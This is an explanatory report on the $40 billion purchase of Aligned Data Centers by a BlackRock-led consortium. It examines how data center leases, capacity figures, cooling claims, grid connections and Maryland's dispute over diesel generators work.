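# The $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers by a BlackRock-led consortium

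## The purchase and the business of leasing data centers

Aligned Data Centers is a Texas company that builds data centers across the Americas and leases them to other companies. Data centers house the computers that cloud services and artificial intelligence depend on, along with the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. On 21 July 2026, a consortium of three investors completed its purchase of the whole company. The buyers were the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), which BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia and others launched in September 2024 to fund data centers and their power supply; MGX, a technology investment company that the government of Abu Dhabi set up in 2024; and Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), an infrastructure investor owned by the asset manager BlackRock. The sellers were funds run by Macquarie Asset Management, an Australian-owned fund manager, and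 their co-investors. The deal valued Aligned at about $40 billion, including debt, which made it the largest data center deal to date by that measure, according to Macquarie Asset Management (2025).

### From talks to closing

Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Nears $40 Billion Aligned Data Centers Deal* (2025) reported on 3 October 2025 that GIP was in advanced talks to buy Aligned and that MGX was involved. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who valued the deal at about $40 billion and thought an agreement could come within days. The buyers and sellers announced a signed agreement at that value on 15 October. According to Aligned Data Centers' *AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP)* (2025), they expected to close in the first half of 2026, subject to regulatory approval and the usual closing conditions.

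Signing a purchase of this size binds both sides to a price and a list of conditions, but the company changes hands only at closing. Macquarie's funds and their co-investors still owned Aligned for the nine months between signing and closing. Press reports from that winter do not always make this clear. On 20 January 2026, for example, W.Media's *BlackRock and Microsoft’s tech consortium raises US$12.5 billion for AI infrastructure development* (2026) described AIP as having acquired Aligned in October 2025. AIP and its partners had only agreed to buy Aligned in October, and they did not own it until six months after the article appeared.

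The purchase closed on 21 July 2026, three weeks after the period the parties had named, the first half of the year. Neither side's announcement gave a reason for the delay. The consortium bought 100% of the equity (the owners' share of the business), and according to Aligned Data Centers (2026), the buyers committed a further $5 billion to pay for growth. Rahman (2026), in *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*, reported the same $40 billion valuation that day.

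The closing changed Aligned's owners, but Andrew Schaap remains chief executive, and the management team and the Dallas headquarters are staying. (The Real Deal's *BlackRock, MGX investing $5B into Aligned Data Centers to supercharge growth* (2026) places the company in Plano, a suburb where Aligned does have a data center, but Aligned itself says Dallas.) Because the consortium bought the company rather than a set of buildings, Aligned should remain its tenants' landlord under their existing leases.

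### How an infrastructure fund works

Macquarie Asset Management and GIP both run infrastructure funds, which invest other people's money in things like power lines, airports and data centers. The manager first collects commitments from large investors. BlackRock's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, lists pension plans, insurance companies, endowments and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) among its clients. The fund then buys a company or a stake in one, often partly with borrowed money. It holds the investment for some years, usually adds capital so the company can expand, and then sells. The investors receive the proceeds, less the manager's pay. BlackRock typically earns a yearly percentage of the assets it manages and, on some portfolios, a performance fee that depends on an agreed benchmark or minimum return.

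Aligned has already been through one such cycle. The fund Macquarie Infrastructure Partners IV first invested in April 2018, and its successor, Macquarie Infrastructure Partners V, bought a further stake in July 2020. Co-investors, who put money into a single purchase alongside a fund, also held part of the company. All of them sold in July 2026, eight years after the older fund first invested.

AIP, one of the buyers, was still raising money while the deal was pending. Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, told analysts on 15 January 2026 that AIP had raised more than $12.5 billion from its founders and from clients, against a first target of $30 billion (AlphaStreet, *BlackRock, Inc (BLK) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). BlackRock arranged and manages the investment, but much of the money at risk belongs to others, even when headlines describe Aligned as BlackRock's purchase.

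### What a data center landlord sells

The consortium bought what is essentially a landlord. Morgan Lewis' *Activating the Colo Model* (2026) describes the basic arrangement, which the industry calls colocation, in which a company places its own servers in someone else's building and the owner supplies power, cooling, physical security and network connections. The space can range from room for a few servers to an entire building.

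*Watt's the difference?* (2026), by the law firm Torys, describes a data center lease as a hybrid of a real estate agreement and a contract for infrastructure services. An office landlord provides usable space and is usually not liable if the electricity or water fails for a few days, but a data center landlord is liable, because the tenant is paying mostly for a working electrical supply. Servers also overheat and fail within minutes without cooling. The lease therefore specifies how much power the landlord must deliver, what range of temperature and humidity it must maintain, and how much backup equipment (batteries, generators, extra cooling units) it must keep ready. If the landlord misses these standards, the tenant commonly gets a rent credit. Tenants often negotiate a right to leave after repeated failures.

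Uptime standards can be very strict. The credit rating agency KBRA (2026) reviewed twelve data centers belonging to QTS, another large American landlord, and noted that QTS had a record of keeping its facilities running at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year.

Leases on large data centers commonly have a first term of 15 years, which the tenant may then extend, according to Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026). In the QTS group, first terms run from 15 to 20 years and renewals from 10 to about 15. These terms are public because the landlords borrowed against the rent. Aligned's leases may differ.

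Some long leases also let the tenant leave early. Clifford Chance warns landlords who want to borrow cheaply never to let a tenant terminate "for convenience", that is, when the landlord has done nothing wrong. Some of the QTS leases allow this for a fee, but KBRA found that the fees would not fully cover the debt attached to those leases. An outsider therefore needs to know a lease's exit terms as well as its length to judge how secure the landlord's income is.

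### Landlords, hyperscalers, neoclouds and AI developers

Aligned names hyperscalers, neoclouds and enterprises as its customers. Hyperscalers, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, run cloud computing at very large scale. They rent out a wide range of computing, storage and software, and they both build their own data centers and lease others from landlords. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda, are newer companies that specialize in renting out computing on AI chips. Enterprises are ordinary businesses that need somewhere to keep their servers.

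An AI developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains and runs AI models. It needs enormous amounts of computing but does not have to own chips or lease data centers, since it can buy the computing from a hyperscaler or a neocloud. Anthropic signed a $45 billion agreement of this kind with Nscale in August 2026, and DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* reported that the two were discussing another of the same size. A cloud company can use such payments to rent data centers from a landlord like Aligned. The roles also overlap, since Google is both a hyperscaler and an AI developer, and some AI developers build their own data centers.

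Aligned's DFW-04, a new data center near Dallas, shows how costs are usually divided between landlord and tenant. In May 2025 the company announced, in *Aligned and Lambda Partner to Power Next-Generation AI Infrastructure* (2025), that Lambda would occupy the building and use it for its cloud of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. A construction filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists Aligned as the owner, gives an estimated building cost of $161 million, and shows that the tenant is not providing the funds. Aligned pays for the building and recovers the cost through rent from Lambda, which runs its computing business inside.

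Tenants are normally responsible for the machines in leases of this size. KBRA states that tenants supply and maintain all the servers in the QTS buildings. This spares the landlord a serious risk, because AI chips go out of date in a few years and whoever bought them bears the loss. But if computing has changed so much by the end of the lease that the tenant no longer wants the building, the landlord has to find another tenant, perhaps at a lower rent. KBRA lists this among the developments that could lead it to lower its rating of the QTS debt.

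Who pays for electricity depends on the size of the lease. datacenterHawk, a firm that tracks the industry, describes three common arrangements. A tenant taking 50 kilowatts or less normally pays one monthly price that includes power. Between 50 kilowatts and 5 megawatts, the tenant pays a set price for each kilowatt of capacity, plus the electricity it uses. Above 5 megawatts, the lease is often "triple-net", meaning the tenant pays the property taxes, insurance, maintenance and electricity on top of the rent. Ten of the twelve QTS leases are triple-net. Power makes up about 75% of the cost of running those buildings, and the tenants pay about 97% of all running costs, so a rise in electricity prices has little effect on the landlord.

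Very large leases follow the same form. In Michigan, a company formed by the developer Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone is building a 974-megawatt campus. KBRA (2026) reports that a cloud subsidiary of Oracle has leased all four buildings on triple-net terms and that Oracle guarantees the leases.

### Why the industry counts in megawatts

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a site can draw electricity, and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). Reuters equated 26 GW with the power used by roughly 20 million American homes, in a report that The Standard carried as *BlackRock, Nvidia-backed group strikes US$40 billion data center deal*. At that rate, one megawatt supplies about 770 homes.

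The industry measures data centers in megawatts because power limits how much computing a building can hold much more than floor space does. A rack (a cabinet of servers) for general computing draws around 10 kilowatts, while a rack of AI servers draws around 60. Two halls of the same area can therefore differ sixfold in the computing they contain. The number of chips that fit inside DFW-04 can't be worked out from its area of 425,500 square feet, but a building's chip count can be roughly estimated from its power capacity. Lambda is the sole tenant of a site in Kansas City that was to open in early 2026 with 24 MW and more than 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, according to the Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Lambda to establish AI factory facility in Kansas City*. That is a little over 400 chips per megawatt, where the megawatts include the power used by everything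 else on the site.

Rent also depends on power, and landlords often quote it per kilowatt. KBRA (2026) gives figures for another landlord's building in Loudoun County, Virginia. The building can deliver about 80 MW to its one tenant, a hyperscaler, which pays a base rent of about $65.1 million a year. That is about $814 per kilowatt a year, or $68 a month. The lease had about 13.8 years left in May 2026, so the landlord could expect nearly $900 million more from it even if the rent never rose.

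The tenant pays for electricity separately. An 80 MW load running all year uses about 700 million kilowatt-hours, so each cent per kilowatt-hour costs the tenant about $7 million a year. At a little over nine cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs as much as the rent.

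## Aligned Data Centers and what its gigawatts mean

In April 2018, when a Macquarie fund first invested, Aligned had two data centers totaling 85 MW. When the sale closed in July 2026, it had 51 campuses and more than 6.4 GW of "operational and planned" capacity, according to Macquarie Asset Management (2026). The second figure is 75 times the first, but they are not directly comparable because the 2018 figure covers two working facilities, while the 2026 figure also includes data centers that Aligned is still building or only intends to build. When they announced the closing, neither Aligned nor Macquarie said how much of the 2026 capacity was operational.

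### From Plano to Latin America

Aligned was founded in 2013 and had only about 100 employees in 2021, according to Sustainalytics' *Second-Party Opinion Aligned Green Finance Framework* (2021), which Aligned commissioned to review its green bond plans. Aligned's first data center, in Plano, opened with 12.5 MW of power on a site meant to reach 30 MW, according to Mission Critical's *Aligned Data Centers Opens Ultra-Efficient Data Center In Plano*. A filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation describes a second building on the same 19 acres. Aligned's other early site was in Phoenix.

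Under Macquarie, the company expanded to Salt Lake City, Chicago, Ohio and Northern Virginia. Trombola's *BlackRock-Led Consortium Buys Aligned Data Centers for $40B* lists two Northern Virginia campuses, in Sterling and Ashburn. Several of the company's sites are on old industrial land. Aligned's *Sustainability* lists a former aerospace plant in Phoenix, a closed semiconductor factory near Salt Lake City and a wartime factory in Northeast Ohio that later made automotive equipment. Such sites often already have a high-capacity electrical connection, which can matter more to a developer than the buildings.

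Aligned entered Latin America in 2023 by acquiring ODATA, which had data centers in Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Chile, according to Macquarie Asset Management's *Accelerating the growth of a market-leading data centre platform*. ODATA operates in São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro, Bogotá, Querétaro and Santiago, according to TeleSíntese's *Consórcio conclui compra da Aligned Data Centers por US$ 40 bilhões* (2026). TeleSíntese also reported that at the closing the buyers announced no new campuses or added capacity for Brazil, and did not say how they would divide the $5 billion of growth money among countries. Some of Aligned's growth since 2018 therefore came from the ODATA purchase, but the deal announcements do not show how many megawatts it added.

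Aligned Data Centers' reported capacity grew while the sale was pending. In October 2025 the company reported 50 campuses and more than 5 GW. Nine months later it reported one more campus and roughly 1.4 GW more capacity. Even if the additional campus was Project Caprock, a 540 MW site in northwest Texas where construction began in the spring of 2026, more than 800 MW of the increase would remain unexplained. Completing a building already in the plan would not raise the total, so most of the increase probably came from new or enlarged plans.

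The count of sites is also easy to misread, because a campus can hold several buildings and Macquarie has at times written "data centers" where Aligned wrote "campuses". The home page of Aligned Data Centers' *Powering What’s Next, Protecting What Matters* gives 87 data centers on the 51 campuses, but describes them as "under management & future development", so that number includes both existing and future buildings.

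### What counts as capacity

A data center's capacity is the most power it can supply, in megawatts. Comparing two capacity figures requires knowing where in each building the power is measured and how much of it has been built.

The power available to the tenant's servers is often called critical capacity, critical load or IT load. KBRA (2026), for example, puts the critical load of the Loudoun County building, whose rent the previous section worked out, at about 80 MW. The site draws more than this from the grid because cooling, lighting and losses in electrical equipment also use power. Engineers express the difference as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a data center uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.35, servers that draw 100 MW need 135 MW from the grid on average, and somewhat more on hot days.

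Whether Aligned's 6.4 GW is server power or grid power makes a large difference. The company's design targets for green bonds are a PUE of 1.35 or below where cooling uses water and 1.45 or below where it does not. At those limits, if the 6.4 GW is server power, the finished sites would draw about 8.6 to 9.3 GW from the grid. If it is grid power, the servers would get only 4.4 to 4.7 GW. Macquarie used the term "critical capacity" for its 2018 figure of 85 MW but not for the 6.4 GW.

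As for how much exists, a planned megawatt can be anywhere between an idea and a working server hall:

- **Running.** The hall has power and cooling, and a tenant can use it. It can still be partly empty.
- **Under construction.** The developer has a site and is spending money on it, but the tenant cannot yet use the space.
- **Powered land.** The developer controls a site and has some assurance of electricity there, but has not started to build. Anton Moldan of Macquarie Asset Management praised Aligned's "land bank with access to scaled near term power".
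- **Intended.** The developer has a later phase on a site plan, or land with no firm supply of electricity.

Customers can also lease capacity at any stage before a building opens. An advance lease makes it much more likely that a lender will finance the building and that the developer will finish it, but it adds no computing until the building opens. For example, a July 2026 entry in the Texas Comptroller's *Data Center Lists* names Lambda, the neocloud, as the occupant and operator of LBB-01, the first building at Project Caprock. *Aligned Begins Construction on 540MW Texas Data Center Campus* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the building is scheduled to go live in the first quarter of 2027.

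Aligned's headline figure combines all of this. In October 2025 the company added the words "including assets under development", but the July 2026 closing announcement, reprinted in tED Magazine's *Private Consortium Completes Acquisition of Aligned Data Centers*, omits them. Macquarie's account of its investment describes the 6.4 GW as "operational and planned capacity" in one place and as "planned future capacity" in another. The second description is presumably a loosely worded caption, since it would exclude every data center now running.

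### What is running, and who rents it

Aligned's notices to lenders, who need to know which buildings earn rent, help only a little in working out what share of its capacity is running. In March 2026 the company arranged a credit facility secured on six "well-progressed" sites, and Aligned Data Centers (2026) said the money was for later-stage development. In July it sold bonds backed by four campuses in three markets. Those campuses had 14 customers, and large tenants with investment-grade credit (a low estimated risk of default) paid more than 90% of the rent, according to Aligned Data Centers (2026).

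At least four campuses were therefore earning rent in July 2026. The true number is surely higher, since a borrower need not pledge everything it owns to one group of bondholders. Neither notice gives megawatts, occupancy or lease lengths. The 90% figure applies only to the four pledged campuses. Borrowers tend to pledge their steadier properties for bonds of this kind, so the rest of the company may well have weaker tenants.

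Rating agencies see much more than the public does. Standard & Poor's gave Aligned's 2021 bonds investment-grade ratings of A- and BBB, according to DLA Piper (2021), a law firm that acted for Aligned. The agency's analysis of the leases behind those ratings does not appear to be public. By contrast, KBRA published the lease terms for twelve QTS buildings and disclosed that consultants estimated all the rents to be below current market rates. No comparable account of Aligned's leases seems to be public, and outsiders do not know how much of its 6.4 GW is running, how full its data centers are overall or how long its leases last on average.

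Aligned's home page carries endorsements from a few tenants: Oracle's cloud business, Lambda and the software company Nutanix. None of the three says in its endorsement how much space it rents. The tenants that pay the most rent may prefer not to appear on the page.

### Following one building's megawatts

DFW-04, the Plano data center that Lambda is to occupy, is about as well documented as any Aligned site, and its history shows how a building moves through these stages. Its planned capacity is 72 MW of computing power. Boyd reported in *Work Underway on 425K-SF Plano Data Center* that the first 9 MW would be ready in June for Lambda to begin installing servers, and that further capacity would follow in 9 MW steps. Full completion was due the next year. By the time of the report, crews had finished the shell of the building and a nearby substation.

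Boyd's article is undated, but the June it refers to was most likely June 2026. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) lists the building's construction period as October 2024 to October 2026. A separate filing with the department covers fitting out 169,600 square feet of data halls for the tenant from 31 October 2025 to the end of 2026. Lambda is unlikely to have installed servers before that work began. The tenant is paying for the fit-out, estimated at $120 million, so the landlord does not bear the whole cost of preparing the building.

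On Boyd's schedule, Aligned should have delivered at least the first 9 of the 72 MW by December 2026. The total would reach 27 MW by the end of that month if a new step followed every three months, or 63 MW if one followed every month, but Boyd did not give the interval. Neither Aligned nor Lambda seems to have announced that any part of the building is in service. The state's record for the shell has the status "Inspection Complete", but that inspection concerns access for people with disabilities, not electricity.

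Aligned's company-wide total has presumably included all 72 MW since the first plans, because "operational and planned" capacity does not change when a building opens. DFW-04 accounts for about 1% of the 6.4 GW. Finding out how much of the total is running would mean repeating this exercise for the other 50 campuses, most of which have fewer public records.

Reports on the building have also confused its capacity with the company total. Nelson wrote in *Aligned Partners With Lambda on $700M Data Center Project in Plano* that DFW-04 alone would have more than 5,000 MW of capacity. That is about 70 times Boyd's figure and matches the total Aligned was then claiming for all its sites.

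Boyd describes a building with 12 data halls, each with 16 to 20 rows of about 40 racks, for a total of between 7,700 and 9,600 racks. With 72 MW, the building could supply each rack with less than 10 kW, which would suit general computing. An AI rack typically needs 60 kW, and the building could power only about 1,200 of those. Either the reported layout is wrong for Lambda's purposes or most of the rack positions will stay empty.

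### How heat leaves a rack

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which the cooling system has to carry outdoors as fast as the chips produce it. With air cooling, fans draw cool air in through the front of the rack, over metal fins attached to the chips, and out the back. Many older data centers push cold air into the whole room, where hot exhaust can mix with it. When that happens, the operator has to cool more air than the servers need.

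Aligned's air-cooling system, Delta³ (also written Delta Cube), collects the racks' hot exhaust in an aisle behind them, enclosed by walls and doors. Cooling arrays next to the racks draw in this air and transfer its heat to fluid in coils. The fluid carries the heat out of the hall, and equipment outside the building releases it into the atmosphere. According to Aligned Data Centers' *Green Securitized Notes Allocation and Impact Report* (2023), the system can handle up to 50 kW per cabinet.

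Air becomes impractical for cooling as racks get denser because it holds so little heat. The heat a coolant can remove each second equals its flow rate times the heat each unit of volume absorbs per degree times its rise in temperature. If the coolant may warm by 15°C, a 10 kW rack needs about half a cubic meter of air per second. A 60 kW rack needs more than three cubic meters, and a 350 kW rack needs about 19, which no ordinary set of fans could force through a cabinet. Water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so one liter per second is enough for the 60 kW rack and fewer than six for the 350 kW rack.

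In the most common form of liquid cooling, coolant runs through a metal plate that sits on the chip. The coolant then passes through a heat exchanger, which transfers its heat to a second loop that leads outdoors, and returns to the chip. The plates usually cover only the hottest chips. Memory, network equipment and power supplies still heat the room, so most "liquid-cooled" halls also need air cooling.

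Aligned launched its liquid cooling system, DeltaFlow, in 2024 and can install it in the same hall as its air system, Delta³. The company claims the two together can support racks of 350 kW and beyond. Facilities Dive described a demonstration at Aligned's cooling laboratory in Phoenix, where large liquid loops run alongside the air system. The attraction for a landlord is mainly commercial, because a hall that can take air-cooled or liquid-cooled racks is easier to lease again if the first tenant leaves. Aligned can also decide late in construction which kind of customer to serve.

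Aligned claims more than 50 patents on its cooling technology. It describes Delta³ as patented, but in May 2025 it was still calling DeltaFlow "patent-pending". The deal announcements do not list the patents or explain what each covers. Such patents protect particular designs, so rivals can still cool chips with liquid in other ways. The technology is also changing quickly. In August, the Department of Energy (2026) described a program that is testing water-free systems for AI racks of 1 MW each, nearly three times the density Aligned advertises.

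### Testing the energy and water claims

Aligned has claimed that Delta³ needs up to 80% less energy and 85% less water than conventional cooling. Sustainalytics repeated both figures in its 2021 opinion, but it took them from Aligned's website, so the opinion doesn't independently support them.

The energy claim can be compared with Aligned's PUE figures. Zuo, a researcher quoted in Penn State's *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers*, estimates that cooling takes about 40% of a data center's electricity. Cutting that by 80% would give a PUE of about 1.13, close to the 1.15 that Aligned guaranteed at its first Plano site. But the design PUE is 1.35 at its later campuses in Salt Lake City and Ashburn, and 1.45 at the one in Northlake, near Chicago. Compared with the 2020 global average of 1.59, these later campuses would use about 15% and 9% less electricity, respectively,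 for the same computing. These savings are worthwhile but much smaller than a casual reader would expect from "80% less energy".

Even the 1.35 and 1.45 are design figures, which engineers calculate before the building operates. They are also the highest values that Aligned's green bond rules allow, so the real designs may be better than reported. In 2021 Sustainalytics encouraged the company to publish its average PUE over the previous twelve months, which would show how the buildings perform in operation, but the 2023 report on the bonds still gives only design values. Sustainalytics reviewed that report in *Aligned Energy Holdings, LP Annual Review* (2024), relying on documents from Aligned and making no site visits.

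The savings in the 2023 report are also hard to reconcile. Aligned estimates that efficient design at the three campuses saves 125,256 megawatt-hours a year and avoids 39,681 metric tons of greenhouse gases, or about 0.32 tons per megawatt-hour. It says renewable energy avoids another 74,313 tons, which at the same rate corresponds to about 235,000 megawatt-hours of electricity use. The claimed saving would then be more than half of what the campuses consumed, but a PUE of 1.35 instead of 1.59 saves only about 18% of consumption. Perhaps Aligned calculated the savings as though every hall were full, or perhaps its renewable figure leaves out electricity that tenants bought for themselves. Either way, the 125,256 megawatt-hours can't be treated as a measured result.

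Aligned's claim to run on 100% renewable power is also narrower than it sounds. On its home page, the company specifies that it matches its North American load with renewable sources, which generally means buying as much renewable energy over a year as the sites consume. At any given hour, the servers run on whatever the local grid supplies.

Water savings are hard to judge because estimates of how much water existing data centers consume vary widely. Most of that consumption is through evaporation, according to S&P Global's *Beneath the Surface*. The Sustainalytics opinion gives a figure of 80 to 130 million gallons a year for a site with 15 MW of servers, or about 55,000 to 90,000 liters per megawatt per day. Moody's Ratings' *Sustainable debt finds a niche in data centers* puts a 100 MW water-cooled site at about 2 million liters a day, or 20,000 per megawatt. A site that used 85% less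 water than the Sustainalytics range would use only about 35 to 60% less than the Moody's figure. Aligned's sustainability page advertises "190%" less water than a legacy data center, which is impossible and may be a display error.

The claim that Aligned's newer designs use very little water on site is better supported. They circulate the same water in a sealed loop and release the heat through dry equipment, so almost nothing evaporates. Moody's notes that such air-based systems use more electricity than water-cooled ones, and Aligned's own PUE limits allow for this trade-off. In a building with 72 MW of servers, such as DFW-04, the difference between a PUE of 1.35 and one of 1.45 is 7.2 MW, or about 63,000 megawatt-hours a year at full load. At nine cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $5.7 million a year, which the tenant would pay under the usual terms for a lease of this size.

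## How planned sites get electricity and local consent

A finished data center earns little until a utility can supply it with power. Before that, the developer needs land, permission to build, a grid connection and permits for backup generators, all of which depend on people outside the company. Aligned has had trouble with several of these.

### From bare land to a working building

The developer first needs land zoned to allow a data center. In September 2025 the council of Harwood, North Dakota, rezoned 320 acres of farmland for light industry so Applied Digital, another Texas developer, could build there, as Greenwood reported in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026). Other cities have become less welcoming. The Real Deal reported in May 2026 that Aligned was planning a complex in the Phoenix suburbs after restrictions in Phoenix itself.

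The Texas Tribune found that more than half of the planned data centers in Texas are in unincorporated areas, where the only local government is a county that typically has little power to block development. Hill County, apparently the first in Texas to pass a moratorium on data centers, withdrew it in June 2026 after a lawsuit and adopted a checklist for developers instead (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*).

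The developer also asks the utility for a connection. The utility's engineers study whether the power plants and lines could serve the new customer when demand is highest, even if a major piece of equipment failed. If not, the utility has to add equipment or the customer has to wait. The number of requests slows this work. By August 2026, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, was considering requests for more than 474 GW, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). That is over five times the highest demand ERCOT has ever served, and about 90% of the new requests came from data centers. Many of these projects will probably never be built, since developers can apply for several sites and use only one.

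A large campus takes its power from high-voltage transmission lines, through a substation that lowers the voltage. Aligned's campus in Glendale, Arizona, will have four buildings and needs a new 230-kilovolt line from the local utility, according to the City of Glendale's *Aligned Data Centers Breaks Ground In Glendale*. For backup power, batteries briefly keep the servers running while diesel generators start, and the generators then run until the grid recovers. The generators usually need an air pollution permit because they burn fuel on site.

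Construction can continue while the utility is working, but the building may be finished first, leaving the landlord with a building it has paid for and can't collect full rent on. At the rate KBRA reported for the building in Loudoun County, about $814 per kilowatt a year, a landlord with 72 MW of idle server capacity would lose about $59 million a year in rent. A tenant that has already bought AI chips also loses money, because the chips lose value while they sit unused.

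### Project Caprock

Project Caprock occupies 313 acres in Hale County, outside the small city of Abernathy in northwest Texas. Aligned plans six buildings there with a combined capacity of 540 MW. That would supply about 415,000 American homes, at the rate Reuters used.

Xcel Energy's local utility will supply the power, according to Baxtel's *Aligned*, an entry in a trade database. The utility is part of the Southwest Power Pool, a regional grid separate from ERCOT's. Aligned probably chose the location largely because of an existing substation called TUCO. Baxtel also lists a data center that Fluidstack, a neocloud, is building beside TUCO on land leased from Aligned, less than half a mile from Aligned's own first building.

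When Aligned Data Centers (2026) announced the start of construction in April 2026, it said it was building and paying for the campus's dedicated electrical infrastructure, which would protect local customers "from any cost impact into the future". Paying for dedicated equipment does not guarantee this, because the campus will also draw on power plants and long-distance lines shared across the region. If Xcel has to add plants or lines, its other customers are protected only if Aligned's rates cover the additional cost. The announcement did not give those rates, or how much of the 540 MW Xcel has agreed to deliver and by when.

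The first building, LBB-01, which Lambda is to occupy, should enter service in the first quarter of 2027. Baxtel lists the second for 2028. As of early December 2026, Aligned does not appear to have announced a new date for LBB-01 or a completed grid connection. If LBB-01 is of average size for the campus, roughly a sixth of the planned capacity could be running by the end of 2027.

### How a battery can shorten the wait

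Aligned's data center in Hillsboro, Oregon, was ready before the grid could supply the 72 MW it needs, and full power was potentially years away. Matt Barnes of Calibrant Energy, which is supplying a battery for the site, explained the delay in Energy-Storage.news' *Turning data centres from a ‘potential liability to a grid asset’* (2025). He said the utility, Portland General Electric, was worried more about the building's demand during peak hours than about a shortage of wires.

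A grid has to be large enough for its busiest hours, so it has spare capacity the rest of the time. A battery lets a new data center use that capacity by charging when demand is low and discharging when the grid is under strain, so the servers can run at full power throughout.

The Hillsboro battery will be able to deliver 31 MW and store 62 MWh, enough for two hours at full output. During those two hours, the building and battery together would need only 41 MW from the rest of the grid. If the peak lasted four hours, the battery could supply an average of 15.5 MW, leaving 56.5 MW for the grid to supply. Portland General Electric will decide when to discharge the battery, so it can count on the reduction when it plans for the peak. The battery loses some energy when it charges and discharges, so it slightly increases total electricity use.

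The site received its first power in 2025, and the battery is meant to let it reach full power. When Aligned Data Centers (2025) announced the project, it said the battery would start operating in 2026. As of December 2026, neither company seems to have announced that the battery is running.

Aligned is paying for the battery, and Calibrant will build and operate it. Both companies say other electricity customers will pay nothing for it. Barnes also argues the project will lower costs for everyone by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more hours of use. This is plausible if Aligned pays more than it costs to serve, but Barnes was describing his own company's product and gave no figures. Calibrant belongs to Macquarie Asset Management, whose funds still owned Aligned when the companies announced the project in October 2025, so the same fund manager was on both sides of the contract.

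### The dispute over diesel generators in Maryland

In May 2023 Aligned asked Maryland's utility regulator to let it install 168 diesel generators of 3 MW each at a planned four-building campus in Frederick County. The design grouped the generators in sevens, with six supporting 12 MW of servers and the seventh in reserve. At that ratio, the 42 generators at each building would have supported 72 MW of servers, the same as at DFW-04.

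Maryland requires a company to obtain a certificate of public convenience and necessity before it builds a power plant. The process includes public hearings and a review of the plant's effects and the alternatives to it. The regulator can exempt plants of up to 70 MW. According to the Maryland Public Service Commission's *Order No. 90830* (2023), Aligned argued that it was proposing 168 independent generators, each well below the limit. The commission's staff recommended approval, partly because the generators would never feed the grid and would normally run together only in an outage.

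Opponents replied that the generators were meant for outages, when all of them would start at once and act as a 504 MW power plant. The Chesapeake Climate Action Network pointed out that this was more than the capacity of C.P. Crane, a closed coal plant near Baltimore. Aligned answered that the generators would seldom run. It had counted six power outages in three years, four of them shorter than five minutes. It also said there was no viable alternative to diesel. It estimated that 48 hours of solar backup would require 340 MW of panels and 2,606 megawatt-hours of batteries. Those batteries would store about 42 times as much energy as the one planned at Hillsboro, which only has to reduce demand for a few hours.

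The commission refused the exemption in August 2023. Aligned asked it to reconsider, and on 10 October the commission allowed up to 70 MW for the first phase while the company applied for a certificate covering the rest. The commission reasoned that the 70 MW limit would have no effect if a developer could divide any large plant into small units. This seems to be the right reading of the rule, since the generators were designed to support one campus.

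Aligned turned the offer down two weeks later and abandoned the project. Powell (2023), in *Letter Rejecting Provisional Order*, wrote on the company's behalf that 70 MW would not support even the first phase. According to the commission's record, that phase called for 24 of the large generators and one 2 MW unit, or 74 MW in all, which is only 4 MW more than the offer. Powell's other objection, probably the more important one, was that Aligned would have had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the first phase without knowing whether the commission would approve the remaining generators. It had already spent tens of millions in Maryland.

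Governor Wes Moore sided with the company and sought a change in the law, as Conduit Street's *Governor Moore “Disappointed” in PSC Data Center Decision, Working on Legislative Remedy* (2023) reported. In its *Support of the Critical Infrastructure Streamlining Act of 2024*, Aligned Data Centers backed a bill to end the commission's oversight of emergency generators that don't supply the grid. An opponent warned in testimony published by the Maryland General Assembly that the whole business park around Aligned's site might eventually have 1,000 generators. Moore signed the bill in May 2024, and Aligned returned to the site that month, according to Data Center Dynamics (2024).

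Aligned still needed an air permit. The Maryland Department of the Environment's *Final Determination Concerning a Permit-to-Construct Application* (2025) approved 168 generators of the original size and four smaller ones, effective 30 January 2025. The permit limits the campus to less than 25 tons of nitrogen oxides (which contribute to smog) in any 12-month period and requires exhaust tests on the first 14 generators. It does not limit how long the generators can run in an emergency, and emissions during an outage may exceed the cap.

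The permit came almost 18 months after the first refusal. Aligned had complained that a certificate would delay it by a year, so leaving and coming back may not have saved any time. But the company got all its generators without the commission's review, and other developers in Maryland can now do the same.

### What neighbors stand to gain and lose

Developers' strongest argument is usually tax revenue. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one company told commissioners in Hood County, Texas, it could add $5 billion to $20 billion to the county's tax base, which is the value of its taxable property. The money a county receives depends on its tax rate and any discount it grants. On $5 billion of property, each tenth of a percentage point of tax brings in $5 million a year.

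States often give up revenue to attract the same projects. Maryland exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment, and the exemption would have covered Aligned's diesel generators.

The case on jobs is weaker. Construction employs many people for a few years, but commissioners and residents in Hood County objected that few permanent jobs remain afterwards. Aligned promises thousands of construction jobs at Caprock but gives no number for permanent ones. It also expects the campus to "infuse $5B into the regional economy", though much of a data center's cost is electrical and cooling equipment that is likely to be made elsewhere. In Maryland, Powell blamed the commission for the probable loss of at least 48,000 jobs, but that number came from a study of the entire business park over 15 years, so it doesn't apply to Aligned's four buildings.

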